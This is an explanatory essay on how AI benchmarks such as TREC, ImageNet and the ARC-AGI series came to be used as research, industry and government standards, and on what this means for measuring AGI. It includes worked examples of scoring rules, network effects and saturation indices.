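# How AI benchmarks become research, industry and government standards for measuring AGI

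## What a benchmark is and what it means for one to become a standard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles or games. Most benchmarks see little use after publication. A few appear repeatedly in research papers, company announcements and government documents, and people come to treat some of those as measures of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability. How a benchmark gains this status is a separate question from whether it measures AGI, and wide use does not show that it does.

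People can also judge an AI system by rating its answers themselves, inspecting the program and proving what it will do, or having it play against opponents, as chess programmers do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, largely because the test set stays fixed, everyone faces the same one, and running it again costs little. He also warns that researchers who optimise for a single number tend to take shortcuts with everything it doesn't measure.

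### The parts of a benchmark

Take an invented benchmark of five tasks. Each task shows a bus timetable and asks for the earliest time at which a passenger can reach a certain stop. The maintainer (the person or body that owns a benchmark, keeps any hidden data and issues new versions) has worked out the correct times in advance. The scoring rule gives one point for an answer that matches the correct one character for character and nothing for any other answer. The final score is the share of points won. One system's results might look like this:

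| Task | Correct answer | System's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:15 | 09:15 | 1 |
| 2 | 10:40 | 10:40 | 1 |
| 3 | 11:25 | 11:05 | 0 |
| 4 | 13:45 | quarter to two | 0 |
| 5 | 16:10 | 16:10 | 1 |

The system scored three points out of five, or 60%. Its answer to task 3 is wrong. Its answer to task 4 is right, but it is written in words and the scoring rule accepts only digits. If the instructions had asked for times in the form 00:00, the same system would probably have scored 80%.

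Those instructions belong to the harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its prompts, memory, tools and limits. Harness effects in real tests can be far larger than 20 points. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small video games without instructions, the third in a series that Chollet began with coloured-grid puzzles. In one variant of a game, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built with knowledge of some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They still favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together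 and people use the system as a whole anyway.

A score of 60% or 80% means little without a human score on the same tasks. Suppose ten adults take the bus test under the same instructions and give 45 correct answers out of 50. The human baseline is then 90%, and the system is 30 points behind people under one harness and 10 points behind under the other. The baseline also depends on who takes the test, since ten bus dispatchers would score higher than ten tourists. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI.

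Some benchmarks build the human baseline into the scoring rule. In *ARC-AGI-3*, if a strong but typical human player finishes a level in *h* moves and a system finishes it in *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. If the person needed 10 moves, a system that needs 100 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25% rather than the 50% it would get without the square. The designers chose the square to widen the gap between systems that play nearly as well as people and systems that finish only after many wasted moves.

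A benchmark can stop being informative without anyone changing it. It is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from one another, as when every leading system answers all five bus questions correctly. It is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a system's training data, so that the system may recall 13:45 instead of working it out. Many maintainers guard against contamination by keeping a hidden test set, a group of tasks that they withhold from the public.

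### De facto and formal standards

A de facto standard is a test that people use because others use it, without any rule requiring it. Researchers already define benchmarks partly in this way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, describes them as typically "chosen by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing models. Being a de facto standard is therefore a matter of degree, and a test can gain or lose that status without any formal decision.

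A formal standard is a written test or method set by a standards body, a regulator or a law, and it stays in force until its issuer changes it. One example is SAE International's levels of driving automation, a numbered scale that regulators, carmakers and journalists all use. A formal standard for AI testing can specify a method without naming a benchmark, leaving the tester to choose the test.

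Adoption means different things for different groups. Researchers adopt a benchmark by reporting scores on it or building on it in their papers. *PotARCin* (2026), for example, builds on the ARC puzzles, which it describes as "a central benchmark for abstract reasoning and fluid intelligence". It mainly uses the 2019 version, which the best models have nearly saturated, to test whether a high score reflects the competence the puzzles are supposed to measure. Researchers can keep studying a benchmark long after its scores stop distinguishing the leading systems.

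Companies adopt a benchmark by including it in a release announcement, the post that presents a new model, usually with a table of scores the company has chosen. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases by six developers over the year to October 2026 and found 39 that reported at least one public coding benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 23 of them. The survey lists 26 different benchmarks for coding alone, so a single appearance in a table is weak evidence that a test has become a standard. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. It takes the headline tables of five release reports from five developers and keeps only the benchmarks that at least two of them cite, on the reasoning that a test several developers chose independently is meaningful evidence of capability. The choices may not be fully independent, since rivals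 can read one another's tables, but such copying is also how a de facto standard spreads.

Companies also drop tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were released without a reported score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Several leading models had already passed 90% on it. In recent reports, leading developers favour harder tests, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam and the later ARC-AGI versions. Saturation is the obvious explanation for a missing score, though a developer may also omit a test because it is expensive to run or the result would be unflattering.

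Governments can adopt a benchmark by running it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency, used the results of 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond and two other public benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method for estimating how uncertain a score is. Governments can also write guidance. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft voluntary guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

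A test's popularity can lead to its official use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed by nine countries and the European Union, advises outside testers to begin by surveying the public benchmarks. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that they check candidates for saturation and the risk of contamination, and consider whether others have already reported results on the same test, since earlier results help validate new ones. Considering earlier results favours tests that are already well known.

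Law and the codes attached to it are the most binding form of government adoption. According to the same guidance, the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the ability under test, not a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. These requirements do not specify a particular benchmark.

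### Four definitions of AGI

A company can report a coding test result without having a view about AGI, but anyone who treats a test as a measure of AGI needs a definition of the term. Current definitions differ enough to require different tests.

Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. *ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Testing for this requires unfamiliar tasks that need almost no prior knowledge, and a measure of how much experience the system uses to master them.

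When a person plays chess well, observers can reasonably infer a general ability to learn, because the person must have learned the game. The same inference fails for a machine, because a developer with enough data can train it to do well at chess, or at almost any task known in advance, without making it any better at learning the next one. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, maintains the ARC tests and promotes them as a measure of progress towards AGI. Its *ARC-AGI Series* likewise rejects the automation of valuable work as a measure of intelligence, while granting that it is a useful goal.

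OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not depend on how a system acquired its skill. A suitable test would take tasks from real occupations and compare the system's output with that of people who do them for a living. Its designers would have to decide which work counts and how much of it amounts to "most". OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in April 2026 in Altman (2026), *Our principles*, and used the term AGI without this definition.

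In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), all then at Google DeepMind, replace a single threshold for AGI with a scale explicitly modelled on the levels of driving automation. They rate a system by the breadth of its abilities and by its performance compared with people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" (later renamed "Exceptional") the 99th. Below these is "Emerging", where they placed ChatGPT in 2023. Above them is "Superhuman", which outperforms everyone.

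"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living" benchmark but does not provide one. The benchmark would include a procedure for agreeing on new tasks, since nobody can list in advance everything a general intelligence might do. The paper leaves open what share of the tasks a system must pass. Its scale also helps explain why two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, since it places OpenAI's threshold at the Virtuoso level and several other well-known definitions at Competent. The paper's assessment of the OpenAI definition is fairly favorable, because the definition concerns what a system can do and suggests a way to measure it. Its objections are that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that economic value seems to require somebody to deploy the system, which law or custom may prevent.

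*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. The division is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total score, and an AI must score 100 to count as AGI.

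By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The resulting test is a wide battery of fairly simple tasks, adapted from those that psychologists give to people. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they have not written a fixed dataset and that anyone may assess the abilities with the best tests available at the time. They also say that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. OpenAI's definition is stricter on this point because it requires high autonomy.

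An imaginary system shows how much the four definitions differ. Its developer has trained it on years of records from every common office job, and it now does most of those jobs better than the staff, without supervision. But it needs a thousand tries to learn an unfamiliar game that a person learns in ten, and by the next day it has forgotten the rules. OpenAI's definition might well include this system if office jobs make up most economically valuable work. Chollet's would exclude it. Its rating on the scale of Morris and colleagues would depend on how heavily the testers weighted learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues regard as essential to generality. Hendrycks and colleagues would take off points for memory, and because they define AGI as a score of 100%, no result on the other nine abilities could make up the loss.

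## How researchers settle on a shared test

Researchers can agree on a test without agreeing on what intelligence is, but for about thirty years AI researchers agreed on neither. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe 1956 to 1987 as a period of competing theories, no shared standard for judging them, and repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. The change came largely from funders, who began to ask for measurable progress on well-specified tasks. This was true above all of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research with military uses. According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), after the slump in AI in the 1980s, government sponsors wanted a more accurate idea of what their grants were buying.

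### The common task method

Researchers call the procedure that came out of this the common task method. A typical round goes as follows:

1. A sponsor chooses a task and gives every team the same data for building its system.
2. The organiser prepares a separate set of test examples and keeps the correct answers hidden.
3. The organiser announces one metric, which will decide the ranking.
4. Shortly before a deadline, the teams receive the test examples, run their systems on them and send in the output.
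5. The organiser scores everything, and the teams meet to compare results and explain what they did.

The Message Understanding Conferences, which a US Navy research centre started in 1988 with DARPA funding, are an early example. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how they worked. Teams used sample military messages to build programs that extracted specified facts. Just before each conference, they received new messages to process without changing their programs. The organisers then compared the output with a hand-prepared answer key. Teams could not tune their programs to the answers, and a sponsor could compare the teams without understanding their methods.

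NIST ran tests of this kind for speech recognition. It scored systems by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a newsreader says ten words and the system gets one wrong and leaves out another, the rate is 20%. In a 1995 pilot on recordings of a radio business programme, the best system had a rate of 27%. For broadcast news, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest rate of 13.5%, against 16.2% the year before. Recordings can differ in difficulty from year to year, so this trend measures progress only roughly. Comparisons between teams in the same year are much more reliable.

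DARPA used the tests to manage its research as well as measure it. Wayne, in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, stresses "objective performance evaluation" as a feature of both programmes. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, recall that the agency adopted common tasks to make its programmes more rigorous. A shortage of shareable data was also holding the field back, they recall, so the Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992 to distribute data.

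### TREC and the value of a shared test

Text search had suffered from that shortage. By the 1980s, academics had statistical methods for ranking documents by their likely relevance to a query, but the largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. Gerard Salton of Cornell University, who had developed many of these methods, lobbied the online search company DIALOG to adopt some of them. The company was reluctant because nobody had evaluated the methods on large collections. A few researchers had access to bigger private collections, but outsiders could not check their results. Rowe and colleagues explain the gap as a market failure, since a company that built a large public collection would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

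DARPA then asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to build a collection for one of its programmes. The collection contained about 750,000 documents, roughly 60 times as many as the old one. Harman suggested opening it to everyone and holding a workshop. About 25 organisations took part in that workshop, the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), in 1992.

A TREC test consists of documents, queries and judgments about which documents are relevant to each query. The judgments are difficult to make because nobody can read 750,000 documents for every query. TREC uses a shortcut called pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge University proposed in the 1970s. Each system submits a ranked list, and human assessors read only the top 100 documents from each. With 25 systems, they read at most 2,500 documents per query, and fewer where the lists overlap. The answers can't leak before the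 deadline because the assessors haven't produced them yet. The weakness of pooling is that a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that none of the original systems ranked in its top 100.

Scoring starts from recall and precision. Suppose a collection holds 10 documents relevant to a query, and a system returns 20 documents, 8 of them relevant. Its recall is 80% (8 of the 10) and its precision is 40% (8 of the 20). Returning more documents tends to raise recall and lower precision, so many TREC tests use a single number that combines the two across all queries.

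In 2005 the contest grew to 117 organisations. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis in which members of Salton's group ran successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection. Most of the systems had improved significantly, and the group's own had gained 20% to 25% a year on one of the two main tasks. Reusing the old collection keeps the difficulty constant, but by then the developers had had years to get used to that collection.

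NIST also commissioned Rowe and colleagues at RTI International, a research institute, to estimate what TREC was worth. They surveyed 404 researchers, 93 of them in the United States, about how much value they got from TREC's resources, and compared the result with a hypothetical history in which TREC never existed. From 1991 to 2009, NIST and its partners spent about $29 million on TREC, and users spent about $1 million taking part. They estimated the benefits at $105 million, or $153 million when they extrapolated beyond the organisations that responded. After discounting at 7% a year, the benefits were between $3.35 and $5.07 for each dollar spent.

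These figures depend on people's guesses about what would have happened without TREC. They also come mostly from its users: 91 of the 93 American respondents had used its test collections, and researchers who got nothing from TREC had little reason to fill in the survey. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out any gain to people who use search engines. It seems fairly safe to conclude that TREC paid for itself, but the exact return is less certain.

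NIST describes TREC as the de facto standard for measuring text search, and its evaluation methods have spread further than its data. In the survey, 71% of American respondents had applied those methods to other collections. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving the field but told RTI that its influence on web search had declined from the early 2000s, when its collections became smaller than those search companies were using. TREC's *Impact* page lists the proceedings of the thirty-third conference, in November 2024.

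### How ImageNet became the reference for computer vision

Unlike TREC, which had a government agency behind it from the start, ImageNet began as an academic project. Fei-Fei Li and a small team spent more than two years collecting photographs and sorting them under the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. They paid large numbers of online workers to check the labels. The team presented the result in 2009 as a conference poster. Li recalled that "people did not believe in data," and according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, ImageNet got little attention for its first couple of years because people doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images.

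In 2010 the team turned part of the database into an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in a paper of the same name, describe a procedure very close to the common task method. All entrants trained their systems on the same labelled photographs from 1,000 categories. The organisers collected new photographs for the test, withheld the labels and scored the entries on a server. They revealed the results when the competition closed, and the entrants met afterwards at a workshop held with a major computer vision conference.

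ImageNet's organisers modelled their contest on PASCAL VOC, a respected European contest that had begun in 2005 and covered only 20 categories. Their slides for the 2012 workshop list complementing PASCAL VOC among the goals, and PASCAL VOC's organisers had agreed to joint branding. Researchers therefore first met the new test alongside one they already trusted.

The usual metric was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five guesses was right. The winner's error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won with an error of 16.4%. Their system, AlexNet, was a neural network with many layers, an approach now called deep learning. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli, notes that AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year and beat the runner-up by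 about ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning. Three of its pioneers, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, later said that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" such neural networks until the 2012 contest.

The result was hard to dismiss because every team had trained on the same photographs and was scored against the same hidden labels. It also made the test more important, since anyone with a new vision method now needed an ImageNet score to compare with AlexNet's. By 2014, more than fifty institutions had entered the challenge, and its organizers, Russakovsky and colleagues, could call it "the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition."

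*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell further, to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. The 2015 rate was lower than a trained person's, which is roughly 5%. The rate reached 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. Alex Berg, one of the organisers, has said that they had tried to drop one part of the challenge in 2014 but met resistance from companies including Google and Facebook, which liked having a common number to cite.

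### Why use concentrates on a few tests

Those companies valued the number because everyone else used it. A score on a popular test can be compared with earlier scores, reviewers know how to interpret it, and somebody has usually already written software to run the test. Economists call this a network effect. In 1989, W. Brian Arthur argued that when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an early lead can grow until even a better competitor cannot catch up. Paul David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, though economists dispute whether that layout is worse than its rivals. Lotfi and colleagues apply Arthur's argument to benchmarks.

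In a made-up example, 100 labs each use one test. To a lab, a test is worth its quality plus 0.05 for every other lab that uses it. The established test has a quality of 5 and a new rival has a quality of 8. At first everyone uses the established test, so each lab gets 5 + 0.05 × 99 = 9.95. A lab that switched alone would get only 8.

| Other labs already using the rival | Worth of staying | Worth of switching |
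|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.95 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 9.45 | 8.50 |
| 19 | 9.00 | 8.95 |
| 20 | 8.95 | 9.00 |
| 50 | 7.45 | 10.50 |

A lab gains by switching to the rival only when at least 20 other labs have already switched, so no lab gains by going first. If all 100 switched, each would get 12.95, which is 3 more than before.

Suppose there are *N* labs, the rival test's quality is higher by *d*, and a lab gets a bonus of *w* for each other lab using the same test. A lab then gains by switching when more than (*N* − 1)/2 − *d*/(2*w*) labs already use the rival. In this example, the threshold is 49.5 − 30 = 19.5.

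Under the formula, an established test can lose its position when saturation lowers its quality. If its quality falls from 5 to 3, staying with it is worth at most 7.95, and the first lab will switch without waiting for others. A sponsor can also move many labs at once. If it funds 20 labs and requires them to use the new test as a condition of their grants, the other labs have a reason to follow. A contest can have a similar effect by giving many teams the same deadline, as the ImageNet contest did and as the Kaggle contests later did for the ARC puzzles.

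Real labs are less tied to one test than the labs in the example, because they can report scores on several. If a second test is cheap to run, labs can adopt it and keep using the established one.

### How concentrated dataset use had become by 2021

Koch and colleagues measured the concentration using records they downloaded in June 2021 from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and automatic searches linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. They removed doubtful links and, for their main analysis, sorted the papers into 133 research tasks, such as image generation. They counted datasets used for training as well as testing, so the results describe benchmarks only indirectly.

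Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, for each task. It is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that value if papers used one of them 28 times and each of the other three 4 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was weaker in language research, where the direction of the change depended on the details of the statistical model.

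The origin of the datasets was even more concentrated. More than half of the 43,140 recorded uses involved datasets from twelve institutions. The study attributed each dataset to the employer of its paper's last author.

Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though they had datasets made for their own. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, but papers used datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluated their systems on datasets designed for the task.

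Network effects would produce this pattern, but so would cost. Koch and colleagues point out that large datasets are expensive to make and sometimes need private material that few institutions have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. They also think that some concentration is healthy, because a community has to study a test closely to learn whether it is any good. Their data cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

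The figures date from a time when most research tasks had their own community and datasets, whereas a company today may run one general model on tests from many of those communities and choose which scores to announce. Use evidently does not concentrate to the same degree in every field. In a more recent count from a small neighbouring field, the study of data about how students learn, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found 172 datasets in 204 papers, used 286 times in total, or fewer than two uses per dataset. Many of the reused datasets had featured in competitions. Winning a prize for the dataset itself led to reuse less reliably, since two prizewinners had six uses each but another had only one.

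### Whether a shared test starves other ideas

Lotfi and colleagues think that concentration does harm that is difficult to see. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. People can also find an unexpected use for an idea, but only if someone has kept working on it. If work needs good benchmark scores to get published and funded, researchers may abandon an idea that scores badly before anyone discovers what it is good for.

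Their main example is the neural network. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time, and most researchers moved to them. A neural network design called the LSTM appeared in 1997 and attracted few citations for years, but it later powered widely used voice assistants. New methods also start at a disadvantage on old tests because established methods have had years of tuning and come with software. The inventor of a new method has to repeat much of that work before a comparison is fair. Benjamin Recht, whom Lotfi and colleagues quote, compares machine learning to an evolutionary search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible".

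Defenders of shared tests can cite the same history. Most of the field had given up on neural networks, but the Toronto team changed researchers' minds with a single contest entry, without first having to persuade a committee that the approach was promising. Text search lacked such a test, and Salton's methods gained little acceptance at DIALOG because nobody had results at a realistic scale to show. The statistician David Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and open competition speed up research because people can easily check one another's results and build on them. Koch and colleagues add that smaller groups can take part once a richer institution has paid for the data.

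Lotfi and colleagues accept most of this but question how much credit benchmarking deserves. They argue that a few researchers kept working on neural networks through decades of disappointing results, and that without them the 2012 contest would have had no AlexNet to reward. That seems right, and it means that a contest depends on work it does little to support.

The argument that benchmarks now suppress such work is less well supported. All the neglected ideas in the paper's examples eventually succeeded, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ones that were lost. They cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but acknowledge that the cost of computing and the influence of industry may also be responsible. One of their examples is evidence against the argument. A conference accepted the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial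 networks, a method for producing realistic images, even though the paper did not claim better results than existing methods and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough.

Their concern is more persuasive where people disagree about what a test should measure. A photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, so a better score on bird photographs has a clear meaning. People still argue about what makes a system safe or consistent with human values, and the first popular test may end the argument before anyone has checked that it measures the right thing. Lotfi and colleagues treat intelligent behaviour as similarly clear-cut, which is reasonable for individual skills. But AGI looks more like safety, because its competing definitions call for different tests, and network effects could favour one definition simply because its test attracted users first.

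The paper's remedies would mostly change how conferences and funders use scores. A conference could rank submissions separately by benchmark results and by novelty, then accept the best from each list. Funders could support unfashionable work for a limited time and check later what came of it. Lotfi and colleagues admit that some of that money would go to ideas that deserved to be ignored. The shared tests would stay in place, and a method developed with this support could still compete on them, as AlexNet did.

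## Designing a test that stays useful

A shared test remains a standard only while its scores distinguish the leading systems. Designers can try to prolong that period by setting tasks that current systems mostly fail, checking that people can do them, having experts write them, including more of them, hiding some from the public, or continually replacing old ones. All of this costs money, and the evidence that it works is patchy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that hiding the test data, a precaution many maintainers rely on, made no clear difference to saturation.

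### Hard for machines, possible for people

A new benchmark needs room above the best current score, but low scores at the start don't guarantee that it will stay useful for long. The Math-500 problems come from mathematics competitions. In the 2021 paper that introduced them, the best model scored 6.9%, and by 2025 the top five models all scored above 98%. No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

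Very low starting scores can also make models hard to compare. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too close together to rank with any confidence.

A low score can also mean that the tasks are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. In many of the tasks that models failed most often, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. A model could become much better at programming without scoring higher on those tasks. Having people try the tasks before release is one way to catch such faults.

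The ARC tests have been tried on more people with each version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98% and together solving every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation recruited more than 400 untrained people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. For ARC-AGI-3, it paid people $115 to $140 to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, playing games that nobody had explained to them. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and that the final benchmark has 135 games.

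The foundation describes the result as "100% solvable by humans". At least one person solved each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players finished only 145 of them (42%). In one game, 2 out of 14 people finished. The designers also favoured people in the comparison by dropping the games that people found too hard. That makes sense for finding things that people can do and machines can't, but it would be a poor way to estimate how far machines are behind in general.

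### Scoring by the number of moves

Most benchmarks give full credit for a right answer however the system reached it. Because ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, its scores can keep rising after systems have learned to finish the games. The squared ratio of human to AI moves is only one step in the calculation, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out in full:

1. For each level, rank the people who completed it by how few moves they took. The middle person's count is the baseline, *h*. With an even number of people, use the slower of the two in the middle.
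2. If the AI completes the level in *a* moves, its level score is (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15. A level it doesn't complete scores 0.
3. Average the level scores within a game, using the level's number as its weight, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1.
4. Average the game scores.

Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 moves. The middle count is 20, so *h* = 20. An AI that takes 25 moves scores (20/25)² = 0.64. Now suppose this is the third level of a five-level game and the AI gets stuck on the last level:

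| Level | *h* | *a* | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1.15 (1.78 before the cap) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 6.07/15, or 40.5%. A further rule caps it at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 66.7%, so that very fast play on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The technical report gives a different formula, which caps *h*/*a* at 1.15 before squaring it. That would allow a level score of up to 1.32 and raise this game's score to 41.6%.

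The early levels count for little because they teach the controls, and a player can sometimes win them by luck. The designers aimed for levels that random moves would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they allowed some opening levels that random moves could solve more often.

Until April 2026, *h* was the second-best person's count and no level could score more than 1. ARC Prize then changed both rules. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest count impossible to reach, so the baseline partly measured luck. The cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level couldn't reach 100%, even after beating it on every other level. ARC Prize says the two changes had a combined effect of about half a percentage point.

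The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. This fits Chollet's emphasis on experience, but it leaves computing costs out of the score. The scale also stops at roughly the median person's performance. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under a harness that OpenAI had designed. A score that high leaves almost no room to measure anything better.

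### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 benchmarks to find out which designs last. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-based benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size and how its makers wrote the questions.

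The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest the test allows. If the scores are close but not near that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still pull ahead. In a talk on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a stagnated benchmark whose scores later began to rise again.

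The saturation index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that chance could produce. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be their scores, as fractions, and *n* the number of questions. Then:

*SE* = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

*SE* is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with *SE*, and close to 0 when the gap is large compared with *SE*.

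On Math-500, the best model scored 0.992 and the fifth scored 0.982. With 500 questions, √*n* is 22.4. The two products in the numerator are 0.0079 and 0.0177, which sum to 0.0256. Dividing by 22.4 and taking the square root gives *SE* = 0.034. The gap between the two scores is 0.010, so *R* = 0.30 and the saturation index *S* = 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions and a gap of 11.4 points, had an index of 0.22.

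Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The totals are the same in the February preprint and the ICML version.

The index's ranking of benchmarks (for example, Math-500 as more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam) is more reliable than these totals. The index divides by √*n*, whereas a statistician would normally divide by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Dividing by *n* would lower the index for Math-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, from "very high" to "low". When Akhtar and colleagues divided by *n* in the conference version, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category, although their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The claim that nearly half are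 saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of divisor.

The index also leaves out half of the definition of saturation, since it doesn't check whether scores are near the top of the scale. The four scores from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 were between 0.1% and 0.5% on 55 games, yet the formula gives them an index of about 0.98. That figure is rough, because the scores aren't simple shares of right answers, but it shows that the index can rate a test as highly saturated even when every model fails it.

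### Which properties went with less saturation

Akhtar and colleagues set out to test five hypotheses. The conference version lists a sixth, about questions made from templates (fixed patterns with blanks to fill in).

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | More of them are saturated, but they are also older (48.9 months on average, against 32.9) |
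| Benchmarks written by people resist saturation better than synthetic or mixed ones | Expert-written ones were less saturated than others of similar age |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open answers | No meaningful difference |
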